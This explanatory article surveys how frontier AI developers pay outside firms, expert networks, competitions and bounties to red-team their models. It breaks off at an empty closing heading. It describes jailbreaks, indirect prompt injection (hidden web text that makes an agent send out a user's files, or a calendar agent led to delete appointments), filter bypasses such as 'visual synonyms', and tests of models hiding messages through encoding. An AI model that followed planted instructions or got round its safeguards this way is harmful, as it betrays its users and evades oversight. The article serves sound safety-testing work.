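# Commercial red-team firms and contracted red-teamer networks for frontier AI

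## What hired red-teaming is and who does it

Red-teaming is attacking a system, with its owner's consent, to find failures before a real adversary does. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red" team played the enemy, and computer security firms later adopted it for staged break-ins. In AI, the target is usually a language model or a product built around one. A red-teamer might be a biologist who spends a day trying to get a chatbot to help with a forbidden laboratory procedure, then tells the chatbot's developer what worked.

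Frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which build the most capable general models, do much of their red-teaming themselves. Google's *Responsibility & Safety*, for instance, describes an in-house team that constantly attacks the company's Gemini models with automated tools. Developers also pay outsiders: specialist firms, individual experts on call, and crowds who compete for prizes.

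Most of these attacks target safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harm, such as a filter that blocks an answer about making a toxin before the user sees it. Developers use several at once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, describes refusals trained into the model, monitors that scan conversations and block dangerous answers, and bans for accounts that keep probing.

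A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, such as a rewording that gets it to answer a request it has just refused. A universal jailbreak works across many forbidden requests without new effort for each, which makes it far more useful to an attacker. OpenAI acknowledges that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model built on deep learning, and says it aims to make them slow and laborious to find. A red team that finds no jailbreaks has therefore shown that they are hard to find, but hasn't ruled them out.

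In indirect prompt injection, the victim is the AI agent's own user. The attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads while working for the user, and the agent follows them, possibly without the user ever noticing. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the example of a user who asks for a summary of a web page that contains hidden text. The agent follows the hidden text and sends the user's private files to a stranger.

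The public learns about most of this testing from system cards, which developers publish with their models to report tests, risks and safeguards. Google calls them model cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, opens with a summary of the evaluations the company ran before release. Developers write these cards themselves and can revise them later. OpenAI changed the Astra card on three dates in its first month, once to correct health scores that a misconfigured test had distorted.

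### Four ways to buy an attack

A developer that wants outsiders to attack its model can hire a firm, which supplies the people, the tools and a written report. It can keep a contracted network of vetted individuals and call on them project by project, as OpenAI (2023) did when it invited experts to join its Red Teaming Network. It can sponsor an open competition, in which anyone who meets the entry rules attacks one or more models for prizes. Or it can post a bounty, a reward paid only for a result that meets stated conditions. Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a bounty for its GPT-5.5 model in April 2026, offering $25,000 for the first true universal jailbreak of its biology safeguards and smaller sums, at OpenAI's discretion, for partial successes. The terms included a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) covering every prompt, answer and message.

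The table shows the usual pattern. Contracts differ, and the parties rarely publish them, so the last two columns are less certain than the first two.

| Arrangement | Who picks the testers | What triggers payment | Who owns the findings | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm on contract | The developer picks the firm; the firm picks its staff | Doing the agreed work, whatever it turns up | The contract decides; the developer normally receives the attack logs | The developer, and the firm where its contract allows |
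| Contracted network | The developer picks each person for each project | Time spent on the project | Normally the developer, under an NDA | The developer; members only with its consent |
| Open competition | Entrants pick themselves, within the organiser's rules | A prize-winning result or rank | Normally the organiser, which shares results with sponsors | The organiser and sponsors, under the competition's rules |
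| Bounty | The developer sets the entry rules; attackers come forward | A result that meets the stated conditions | The bounty's terms decide, often in the developer's favour | The developer; the finder only as the terms allow |

These arrangements overlap. Gray Swan, a security firm, runs open competitions in its Arena, which by its own count has drawn more than 15,000 red-teamers. In *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, the firm offers developers private testing by the Arena's top performers and an automated attacker that it trained on entrants' strategies. A competition can therefore supply both recruits and data for the firm's contract work. Developers also combine arrangements. Anthropic, for example, has reported external red-teaming and a live bug bounty under separate headings in the same system card.

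### How an engagement runs

An engagement is one contracted piece of testing, with a client, a period and a fee. The parties first agree on its scope, which covers what the testers may attack, with what access and for how long, and what counts as a success. These choices can largely determine the result. OpenAI ran some jailbreak tests on Astra alone and others on the model together with the filters that surround it in the product. The filters might have blocked some attacks that succeeded against the model alone. Results also depend on which styles of attack are permitted. VentureBeat reported that Promptfoo, a maker of testing software, measured a jailbreak success rate against GPT-5.2 of 4.3 per cent at baseline and 78.5 per cent when attacks ran over several turns of conversation. Testers limited to single messages would have missed most of those successes.

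The contract then sets the fee and the confidentiality terms, and the developer gives the testers access. With black-box access, testers see only what an ordinary user sees. OpenAI gave the four private organisations that tested Astra's safeguards what it calls grey-box access, a special testing connection that showed them at which stage the safeguards had blocked an attempt. OpenAI's own red-teamers had still more access, and much of their work drew on the model's private reasoning and the company's internal safeguard policies. Timing also affects what testers see. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that the company gave outside evaluators an early version of the model. Early access leaves time to fix problems, but the released version may behave differently.

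People and software work together during the attack period. The period can be too short for the job. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, examined a different aspect of Astra, and OpenAI acknowledges in the card that limited time made that analysis less thorough. OpenAI prefers to rehire organisations that know its models, on the grounds that they learn its policies and refine their methods from one launch to the next.

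Someone must then decide which attempts count. For Astra, OpenAI graded jailbreaks in two steps. It first measured how much help a jailbreak unlocked that OpenAI's policies forbid, and then how much the jailbreak degraded the model's abilities, because an attacker has little use for a model that can no longer do the task. For hacking, graders tested the jailbreak on part of ExploitBench and then on the full set. ExploitBench consists of 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine that a model must turn into working attacks.

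OpenAI reports that the four organisations found no jailbreak that met these criteria. The result is meaningful because the testers were experienced attackers with better access than the public gets. However, it does not mean they found no jailbreaks at all, because OpenAI set the criteria, and a method that unlocked little or left the model badly impaired could fall short of them. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that drew out help with developing exploits. The company says it has put mitigations in place but gives no severity ratings for these jailbreaks, so readers cannot tell whether the outside testers missed something serious or whether these jailbreaks would have fallen short of the criteria.

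Testers who make many attempts usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the forbidden result. Many published rates instead give the chance of at least one success in a run of attempts. Gray Swan tested Astra on 1,810 indirect prompt injections collected from its 2026 competitions and estimated an 8.5 per cent chance of at least one success in 15 attempts per scenario, against 27.0 per cent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^k, and 8.5 per cent over 15 attempts would correspond to about 0.6 per cent per attempt. This calculation only illustrates how much the two kinds of figure can differ, because real attempts are not independent and scenarios vary in difficulty. The attacks also came from a fixed collection, and an attacker who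 adapted to Astra might do better.

According to *Gray Swan*, a set of notes on Anthropic's testing of its Claude Mythos Preview model, the firm Gray Swan and Anthropic together found and corrected grading errors in a Gray Swan benchmark, and the published numbers use the corrected grading. Correcting errors is desirable, but here the company being tested helped correct the grading of its own model.

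The testers then report their findings. Gray Swan promises its clients reproducible transcripts, severity judgements and the raw data from every attempt, and OpenAI asks its testers for full attack logs so that its engineers can repeat each finding. Some firms stay on to help with repairs. Calif, a security firm whose clients include frontier developers, says it does this because finding a problem doesn't fix it.

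The developer makes the final decisions about what to fix and what to tell the public. It has good reason to withhold some findings, since attackers could use a published jailbreak. OpenAI says that its public account of Astra's safeguards summarises a longer internal report, and that its leadership relied on the internal report when it approved the launch. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a developer is withholding information for security or for its own convenience. When Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro late and without detailed red-teaming results, the AI governance expert Kevin Bankston told Fortune that this suggested Google had not finished its safety testing before release. He said it was also possible that Google had finished the testing but now withheld results until a model was available to all its users.

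### Who does the testing

Gray Swan may be the red-team firm that appears most often in system cards. It claims that its outside evaluations are cited more than those of any other AI red-teaming partner, and rival developers report results on its benchmarks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, for example, reports that a sister model, Mythos 5, had the best score yet on a Gray Swan test of prompt injection.

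Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, concentrates on cyberattacks. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all hired it to stress-test how people might misuse their models for hacking or fraud. Much of its work measures what a model can do rather than whether its safeguards hold. Developers can use these measurements to judge how much the safeguards have to contain. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

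Haize Labs, a start-up that built software to search for jailbreaks automatically, did paid testing for developers until it was sold in September 2026. Scale AI also sells red-teaming, though it is better known for supplying the labelled data that developers use to train their models.

The other firms named vary with what is being tested. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists the consultancy Deloitte as an expert red-teamer in the biological testing of Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, and VentureBeat's comparison of developers' disclosures includes the firms Vaultis and Dreadnode. Calif displays the names of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI on its website. Developers often do not name their testers. OpenAI does not identify the four organisations that attacked Astra's safeguards, and the AI Agent Index found that Google mentioned "external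 raters" in the red-teaming of its Gemini app without naming them. Without a name, readers cannot check a tester's record or its other business with the developer.

Nonprofit and government evaluators appear in the same system cards and often do similar work. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, found that a safeguarded version of Astra refused 82.9 per cent of the requests it should have refused, compared with 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also allowed fewer harmless requests, 95.3 per cent compared with 99 per cent. METR, another nonprofit, tested models for Anthropic in 2026, and Anthropic cites METR's findings to support its own risk assessment.

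Among government bodies, the American counterpart to the UK AI Security Institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI had early access to OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, later attacked the released product and found new vulnerabilities in it. A public body does not depend on fees from the companies it tests, though it still needs their cooperation to see a model before release. Nonprofit status is a weaker sign of financial independence, because it governs only what an organisation does with a surplus, and a nonprofit may still be paid by a developer for a particular test.

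### Red-teaming and audit

In an audit, a party meant to be independent examines something against a stated standard and gives an opinion that others can rely on. For example, an accountant checks a company's books against accounting rules and signs a statement for its investors. An AI auditor might check whether a developer ran every test that its published safety policy requires before a launch, and report what it found.

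Red-teamers have no such standard to check against. They look for whatever breaks, and Calif advertises its security assessments as "original research, not a checklist run". The client receives a list of failures. A short list may mean that the system is strong, or that the testers were weak, rushed or confined to a narrow scope, and nobody signs an opinion saying which. OpenAI also distinguished red-teaming from auditing when it launched its network in 2023, describing the work as a complement to practices such as third-party audits. Gray Swan promises documentation that will satisfy regulators and auditors, which makes its reports evidence for an audit.

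Who hires a red team matters as much as how it tests. In most frontier red-teaming, the vendor hires the red team, but Calif also reviews products for prospective buyers and tells them it has "no relationship with the vendor to protect".

Developers and specialist firms defend that arrangement by arguing that hired experts find the most, because they know the subject, learn the client's systems and can safely receive access that no company would give to strangers. Organisers of competitions and bounties argue instead that thousands of people with money at stake will find attacks that would not occur to a small panel. Whichever group finds more, critics argue that the company under test should not choose and pay its testers, least of all when it also grades the findings and writes the public account. On that view, the clean result from Astra's four unnamed testers would be more credible if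 someone other than OpenAI had picked them.

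## The case for hired specialists and vetted experts

Some red-teaming results are dangerous if they spread. A jailbreak that gets a model to help with a biological weapon works for anyone who learns it, so whoever finds it should keep it secret until the developer has fixed it. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) recommends strict controls on access and disclosure for this reason. A developer that hires named people under contract knows who has seen an attack and can hold them to an NDA.

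A contract also lets a developer share models that it would never give to the public. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving outside assessors early models, models with fewer safeguards and, in some cases, the models' written reasoning. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* reports that OpenAI switched off its biological content filters in 2026 so that SecureBio could examine what knowledge the model had. With the filters on, a tester who gets no answer may not know whether the model lacks the knowledge or a filter blocked the answer. The difference matters because an attacker who gets past the filters will have access to whatever knowledge the model has.

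Few people can judge a frontier model's answers on specialist subjects. A layperson may believe a faulty recipe that a chemist would often recognize as unworkable. OpenAI told NIST, the American standards agency, that "it is challenging for any one entity to hire world-class experts" in every subject that matters to AI safety. A developer may need a specialist in one family of toxins for a week, but not all year.

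A single expert's judgement can lead a developer to add safeguards to a product. OpenAI's *System Card* for ChatGPT Images 2.0 (2026) describes a test in which the company had the model draw infographics that might help a novice make dangerous substances, then asked a bioweapons expert to check them. The expert found that a limited number were accurate enough to be potentially helpful. OpenAI then applied the safeguards it uses for models with high biological capability, including a new policy written for images. OpenAI does not say whether the expert came from outside the company, but the case shows why a developer would want to hire such experts.

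Defenders of hired testing also cite the testers' skill at attacking models. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) argues that "safeguard testing should match the adversary". It gives the example of the UK AI Security Institute, whose experts found a universal jailbreak for hacking requests to GPT-5.5, then built software that applied the jailbreak automatically and kept it going after the safeguards blocked an attempt. OpenAI argues that a test with simple prompts would have supported only the narrow claim that the model resists simple prompts. The institute is a public body, but the argument also applies to a hired firm with enough time and tools.

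Closed testing can also produce results before launch, when a developer can still act on them. Testers of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 found they could get sexually explicit pictures by using "visual synonyms", which describe something innocent that looks like the forbidden thing. OpenAI strengthened its defences before releasing the system.

Ahmad and colleagues add that independent experts reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest. This is the weakest part of the case, because OpenAI still chooses the experts. They do have a smaller stake in a launch than employees, and OpenAI says it never makes an assessor's pay depend on the result.

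### The experts who tested GPT-4

OpenAI first brought in outside red-teamers for a major launch with DALL-E 2 in 2022, then used them on a larger scale for GPT-4. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts that month, about seven months before release. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, more than 50 took part. They included specialists in chemistry, biological and nuclear risks, cybersecurity, disinformation, economics, law, education and healthcare. Others worked on fairness, human-computer interaction or alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

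These experts worked with an early version that followed instructions but had few safeguards, and with later versions whose safeguards were still in development. OpenAI's account omits the raw model, which had learned only to continue text, because the experts struggled to get the behaviour they were looking for from it.

Red-teamers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines to see whether the model would help someone seeking a weapon. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours with no loss of accuracy. But they could not get it to design new biochemical substances, and its longer answers were more likely to contain errors. Contracted cybersecurity experts found that it could explain some flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at writing attacks that exploited them. GPT-4 could also rival human propagandists in many areas, especially with a human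 editor.

OpenAI credits the experts with identifying risks that led to further research and testing. Before release, it trained the model to refuse more requests and built new classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) to help spot misuse. For example, the early version had suggested where to look for unlicensed guns, and the released version refused. The experts' share of the improvement is unclear because OpenAI doesn't trace each change to a particular tester, and it also drew on its own tests and on data from people's use of earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged that many of the risks remained.

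Red-teamers noticed that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, which turns ordinary writing into strings of letters and digits. Ahmad and colleagues report that OpenAI followed up by building tests of whether one model could encrypt or compress a message that another could read.

OpenAI selected experts for their research or industry experience, and they typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries. The company said their backgrounds probably influenced how they interpreted risks and probed the model's politics and values. It also thought its way of finding researchers favoured the risks that already worried academics and AI companies.

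### The OpenAI Red Teaming Network

In September 2023 OpenAI opened its Red Teaming Network, a standing list of experts that would replace one-off recruitment before each major launch. It invited experts from around the world and said it also wanted to work with research institutions and civil society groups. Applicants did not need technical skills or experience with AI. The company listed 26 fields as examples, including biology and cybersecurity but also anthropology, child safety, finance and steganography (hiding messages inside other material).

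OpenAI looked for people with demonstrated expertise, a commitment to AI safety and no conflicts of interest. It also wanted people from different regions and under-represented groups, and people who spoke more than one language. These criteria addressed much of the bias it had admitted in the GPT-4 testing.

Membership does not guarantee work. OpenAI selects members for each project based on fit and agrees the hours with each person. It told applicants that the commitment could be as little as 5 to 10 hours a year. A member might test a new model, or test a model already in public use on one subject. The company pays for time spent on projects and requires an NDA. Between projects, members can discuss methods and general findings.

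By 2024 OpenAI was running much larger campaigns. For GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations, it worked with more than 100 outside red-teamers from 29 countries, who together spoke 45 languages. The fields of expertise OpenAI lists for them closely match those in the network's call for applicants, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that many were members.

Applications closed on December 1, 2023. OpenAI said then that it might reopen them, but the application page still lists them as closed.

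It is unclear whether the network still operates in 2026. OpenAI (2025) described it as "extensive" in a February 2025 update on its voluntary safety commitments. The last clear sign of activity is OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), dated September 30, which says OpenAI worked with outside testers from its "Red Team Network" to test a video generator. The 2026 card for ChatGPT Images 2.0, an image generator, does not mention the network. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), published in September 2026, describes only automated tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) credits "expert humans and external testers", who may or may not include members of the network.

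OpenAI does not appear to have announced an end to the network, and the company's outside testing continues. It has advertised for a biosafety red-teaming specialist to guide internal and external work. In March 2026, it also launched a public bounty for safety problems, which gives outsiders another way to take part while the network's application form remains closed (OpenAI, 2026).

### How OpenAI designs a campaign

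Ahmad and colleagues, who wrote about OpenAI's practice from inside the company, divide a campaign into four steps.

The first step is to choose the testers. OpenAI's own staff usually decide which areas to test, because they have seen the early results and know where the model has improved. For each area they write questions and a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, how, and to whom. The questions and threat model determine what kind of testers they need. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own. For the image generator DALL-E 3, misleading pictures and bias were more important, so experience with those problems mattered more than a chemistry degree. Outside testers can then narrow or widen the list of areas.

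The second step is to decide which version of the model the red-teamers will attack. Ahmad and colleagues compare four kinds of access, none of which exposes every flaw.

| Version | What testers can examine | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased, without safeguards | The model's basic abilities, early enough to guide training | Hard to use, and unlike the product that the public will get |
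| Unreleased, with some safeguards | Trained refusals, and abilities added in later training | Still unlike the finished product |
| Unreleased, with safeguards in both the model and the surrounding system | Most of the defences together | May lack account bans and other responses to misuse |
| Released product | All the defences, as users meet them | Results come after the public has access |

A developer that wants to know both what its model can do and whether its defences hold needs more than one round of testing.

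In the third step, OpenAI gives testers an interface and instructions. Some testers get an API, which lets their own software send many prompts. Others use the product as a customer would, which is slower but closer to real use. Testers may also use a platform that shows several of the model's answers side by side and asks set questions about them. The instructions describe the model, its known limits, its safeguards and the areas of most concern. OpenAI often lets testers explore freely when it is looking for new kinds of risk, but it may specify the subject, the imagined attacker and the form of the report when checking a known one. Testers usually record each prompt and answer, the type of problem, how serious they think it is, and why.

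The fourth step is to turn the findings into tests that OpenAI can repeat. Staff first decide whether each example breaks an existing policy. If no policy covers it, they must write one or change what they want the model to do. GPT-4o's testers, for example, found that the model sometimes unintentionally imitated the user's voice. This created a risk of fraud and was also not how the product should behave, so OpenAI built a check for any departure from the approved voices.

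OpenAI used a longer process for DALL-E 3, turning a few testers' discoveries into a large test it could run without them. The testers had found gaps involving misleading images, sexual content and self-harm, and OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts like theirs. Because a language model rewrote each user's request before DALL-E 3 drew anything, a GPT-4 classifier checked whether that model had refused the bad requests or made them safe.

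For Sora 2, OpenAI collected thousands of prompts through red-teaming and ran them through a version of the video model without the usual refusals. It then tested whether its filters caught the results. Depending on the subject, the filters blocked 95.1 to 99.7 per cent of unsafe material and passed 94.6 to 99.1 per cent of harmless material. These figures cover only attacks that red-teamers had already devised.

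OpenAI still works this way, and tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds. It reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. To check that a model had not just learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts in another set of jailbreak tests from an automated attacker not used in its training.

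### The limits that its designers admit

Ahmad and colleagues write that red-teaming is no "panacea". A campaign examines a system at one moment, and developers often change their products afterwards. Campaigns also take a lot of money and staff time, which smaller organisations may lack. Repeatable tests spread that cost, which is one reason for their strong interest in such tests.

Red-teaming can harm the people who do it, because they must think like attackers and spend hours with violent or hateful material. This may be especially hard on members of the groups the material targets. The paper recommends mental health support, fair pay and informed consent. It also warns that early access to a model may give testers an unfair head start over others in research or business.

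The case for experts also weakens over time. As models become more capable, people need more knowledge to judge whether an answer is dangerous, so fewer people can do the job. Stronger safeguards also make each jailbreak harder to find. Ahmad and colleagues expected automated attackers to take over some of the work and leave people with the most valuable parts, which has begun to happen. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) describes an internal system that tries an attack, reads the response and adjusts its next attempt.

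The paper also says that red-teaming needs "externally specified thresholds" and some way to hold developers accountable for the risks testers find, a significant concession from OpenAI's own staff. For Astra, nearly two years later, OpenAI still set the criteria a jailbreak had to meet.

### What invited experts can see

Critics of closed testing object that experts see only what the developer invites them to see. OpenAI's own account of its campaigns strongly supports this objection. The company chooses the areas to test, the testers and the model version, and it writes the instructions. Even when the UK AI Security Institute broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, it did so on malicious requests that OpenAI had supplied. A chemist asked to test the model on toxins may never learn that it also gives dangerous medical advice.

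Defenders can reply that no single campaign has to find every problem. When it opened the network, OpenAI promised to "emphasize new perspectives" in later campaigns, so the next group may notice a problem that one group misses. Open-ended instructions also let testers follow problems that the company did not anticipate. The imitated voices in GPT-4o show that red-teamers can find failures that are not simply breaches of an existing content policy.

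Rotating testers answers part of the objection. New people bring different knowledge and habits, and the GPT-4o campaign covered a far wider range of languages and countries than OpenAI described for GPT-4. But new people still work within limits that OpenAI sets, and if it leaves a feature out of every campaign, no invited tester will examine it. OpenAI also has reasons to bring back the same people, since it prefers organisations that already know its models. The security firm ControlPlane says one of its staff tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Operator, o3-mini and Deep Research.

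Applications have been closed since 2023, so new perspectives must come from members who have not yet taken part in a campaign or from people OpenAI approaches. OpenAI could show how much its testers rotate by publishing the number of first-time testers in each campaign, without naming anyone.

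## The case for open competitions and bounties

A developer that invites testers has to guess who will find flaws, whereas the results of an open competition show who was good at it. Prizes also give people a reason to keep trying after hours of failure. HackerOne, which runs bounties for other firms, credits outside researchers with "finding flaws others might miss" in its article *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*.

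HackerOne has an obvious interest in that claim, but government testers make a similar one. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that security tests must keep changing because real attackers tailor their methods to each new defence. Competitors also adapt as they attack current models, see what fails and try something else.

Supporters also argue that a competition makes results harder to bias. If the organiser hides the models' names, entrants cannot go easy on a sponsor's model or concentrate their attacks on a rival's. If an outside body settles disputes over what counts as a success, the developer cannot decide them itself, as OpenAI could when it graded jailbreaks of Astra.

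### The 2025 agent challenge

The best-documented example is the challenge that Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute held from March 8 to April 6, 2025. Entrants attacked 22 AI agents, each a language model with simulated tools such as a shop checkout or a patient database. The models came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Amazon, xAI, Meta, Cohere and Mistral. Several were not yet public, and entrants saw only the models' code names.

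Gray Swan released 44 scenarios in four weekly waves. Each described an agent, a forbidden behaviour and the conditions for success. In one, entrants had to get an AI medical clerk to reveal another patient's records. In another, they planted text in an event listing to make a calendar assistant delete all its user's appointments. Some were less serious, such as persuading a finance agent to go off topic and explain why cereal is a soup.

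*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a competition in which nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to break AI models, of which about 62,000 succeeded. Every model produced every behaviour that entrants tried to elicit from it. The success rate per chat ranged from 1.47 per cent for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning to 6.49 per cent for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. More capable models were not consistently harder to break.

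Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models, including two from outside the challenge. With one attack per behaviour, models failed on 20 to 60 per cent of behaviours. With ten attacks per behaviour, most models failed on nearly all of them. Because these attacks had already worked on at least one model, the results show how well successful attacks transfer between models, not how easily a newcomer could devise one.

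The UK institute was the main sponsor, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers added money. According to Gray Swan (2025), the pool of $171,800 went to 161 people. Prizes went to entrants with the most breaks, to the fastest, and to the first to break a given model on a given behaviour, and some were for first-timers. Entrants could also win money by flagging harmless requests that a model refused, which gave developers evidence of excessive caution. The top ten won fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and the UK institute. Croft reports in *Agent Red-Teaming* that Gray Swan has since hired or contracted more than fourteen winners of Arena competitions.

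Software judged each attack first. If success meant using a tool in a forbidden way, a program could check the agent's actions, for instance whether it had changed the wrong user's record. If success depended on what the agent wrote, three language models judged the conversation by majority vote. Some behaviours required both checks. An entrant whose attack failed could make a limited number of appeals each day to a stronger model, then ask for a human ruling. The UK institute handled the human appeals and helped calibrate the automatic judges. The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, was a co-judge.

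The judges still made mistakes. One behaviour required an agent to write in French against its instructions, and an entrant passed by having it repeat "week-end", a French word that looks English, 100 times. Another required an agent to knowingly overcharge for insulin, and an entrant passed by convincing the agent that the insulin was ten times stronger, so the price seemed fair. Entrants had an incentive to appeal rejections but not to report undeserved successes, so the remaining errors probably inflate the total.

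### Why the published counts differ

Zou and colleagues report "over 60,000" successes in one place and over 62,000 in another, but the difference is only rounding. Gray Swan's results for each model add up to 62,137 successes in 1,797,957 chats, or about 3.5 per cent.

CAISI's figures are much smaller, with over 250,000 attempts by more than 400 people against 13 models, because its summary describes a later Gray Swan competition. That competition used newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.5, and was limited to indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. Most scenarios were harder for attackers than those of the earlier challenge because they had to make the agent carry out the harmful action and then write a final answer that gave the user no hint of it.

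| | Agent challenge, March–April 2025 | Later indirect-injection competition |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Participants | Nearly 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | 1,797,957 | 271,588 |
| Successes | 62,137 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | About 3.5% | About 3.2% |
| Prize pool | $171,800 | $40,000 |

The two success rates are close, but the models and tasks differ too much for the comparison to show whether defences had improved. Zou and colleagues also give an average success rate of 12.7 per cent across categories of behaviour. If 12.7 per cent of all chats had succeeded, there would have been about 228,000 successes, so the average must come from a different calculation.

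The choice of denominator can change a reported success rate by a factor of four. In the later competition, entrants could try an attack privately as often as they liked before submitting it to the judges. About 12.8 per cent of the 67,634 submissions succeeded, but the rate falls to 3.2 per cent if private attempts are also counted. A developer could honestly report either figure.

### Anthropic's bounty and public demo

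Anthropic has tested one kind of defence, called Constitutional Classifiers, with both an invited group and an open crowd. These classifiers are filters that check what a user asks and what the model answers. Anthropic wrote rules describing permitted and forbidden content, had a language model generate examples of both, and trained the filters on those examples.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the invited bounty, which Anthropic ran through HackerOne. Anthropic chose 405 of 800 applicants for their available time, experience and ethical judgement, and about 183 took an active part over two months. They had to get a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, protected by a prototype of the filters, to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the jailbreak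 got the model to answer. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high as a typical answer from a model with no safeguards. For most of the programme, participants could revise a report once after learning which answers had passed.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gave, though nine answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail, no report answered more than five. They estimate that participants spent about 4,720 hours, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, and base their headline claim of more than 3,000 hours on the lower end. Anthropic paid participants $95,000, including almost $3,000 for answering surveys about time spent.

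The prototype would have refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. A filter that blocks this much can resist jailbreaks more easily than one a company could sell.

The public demo, described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), ran from February 3 to 10, 2025. This time there were eight questions, all about chemical weapons. Two days in, Anthropic announced $10,000 for the first person to get past all eight and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. The company counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work.

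The defences held for five days. Over the next two days, four participants, including a two-person team, got detailed answers to all eight questions. Anthropic judged that the team had found a universal jailbreak. It considered another participant's jailbreak borderline because the method needed parts of an answer fed into it. The other two participants had used methods that did not qualify. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total, including extra prizes for the two who had missed the announced ones.

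The two tests were too different to conclude that an open crowd found in a week what an invited group had missed in two months. The crowd faced fewer questions on a narrower subject and could use an automatic grader throughout, while invited participants usually got feedback on a report only once. Still, the demo shows that a clean result from one group of attackers is weak evidence of what the next group will find. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) reports that in over 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack on a successor system drew fully detailed answers to all eight target questions.

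Anthropic ran both tests and decided which results counted. During the invited bounty, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic traced it to a fault in the set-up, which let the model write up to 128 more tokens, roughly 100 words, after the filter detected harmful content. It ruled that the filters had not failed. That ruling is reasonable for research on filters, but an attacker would not care which part of the system was at fault. Sharma and colleagues accept that developers need to test the surrounding system too.

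The programmer Simon Willison objected to making a universal jailbreak the target, because he thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps. Anthropic did pay for partial results in the invited bounty, and Sharma and colleagues report them, but its headline finding was that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

Sharma and colleagues defend the stricter target by arguing that a novice would need reliable help with many steps of a weapons project. If an attacker has an independent 60 per cent chance of getting detailed help with each of ten steps, the chance of getting it with all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6 per cent. This calculation supports Anthropic's choice for a novice who needs help from start to finish. It does not apply to a trained chemist who is stuck on one step, for whom a partial jailbreak may be enough.

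### The October 2026 competition

Gray Swan's October 2026 competition, IPI Black (short for indirect prompt injection), offered a prize pool of $300,000, about 1.7 times that of the 2025 challenge. Entrants had three weeks to attack production agent harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools and data in a finished product. The 2025 challenge used simulated tools, so its results could not show whether a real product's defences would have stopped an attack. A successful attack on a production harness is closer to one a criminal could use.

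Reflection AI, which releases models for anyone to download, co-sponsored IPI Black and entered its own model, Beam. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists the competition under "Predeployment Third Party Assurance Evaluations", next to tests by Gray Swan and Irregular. The attackers were third parties, but Reflection helped pay for the event, so someone who read only the heading could think the check was more independent than it was.

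### From breaks to real attacks

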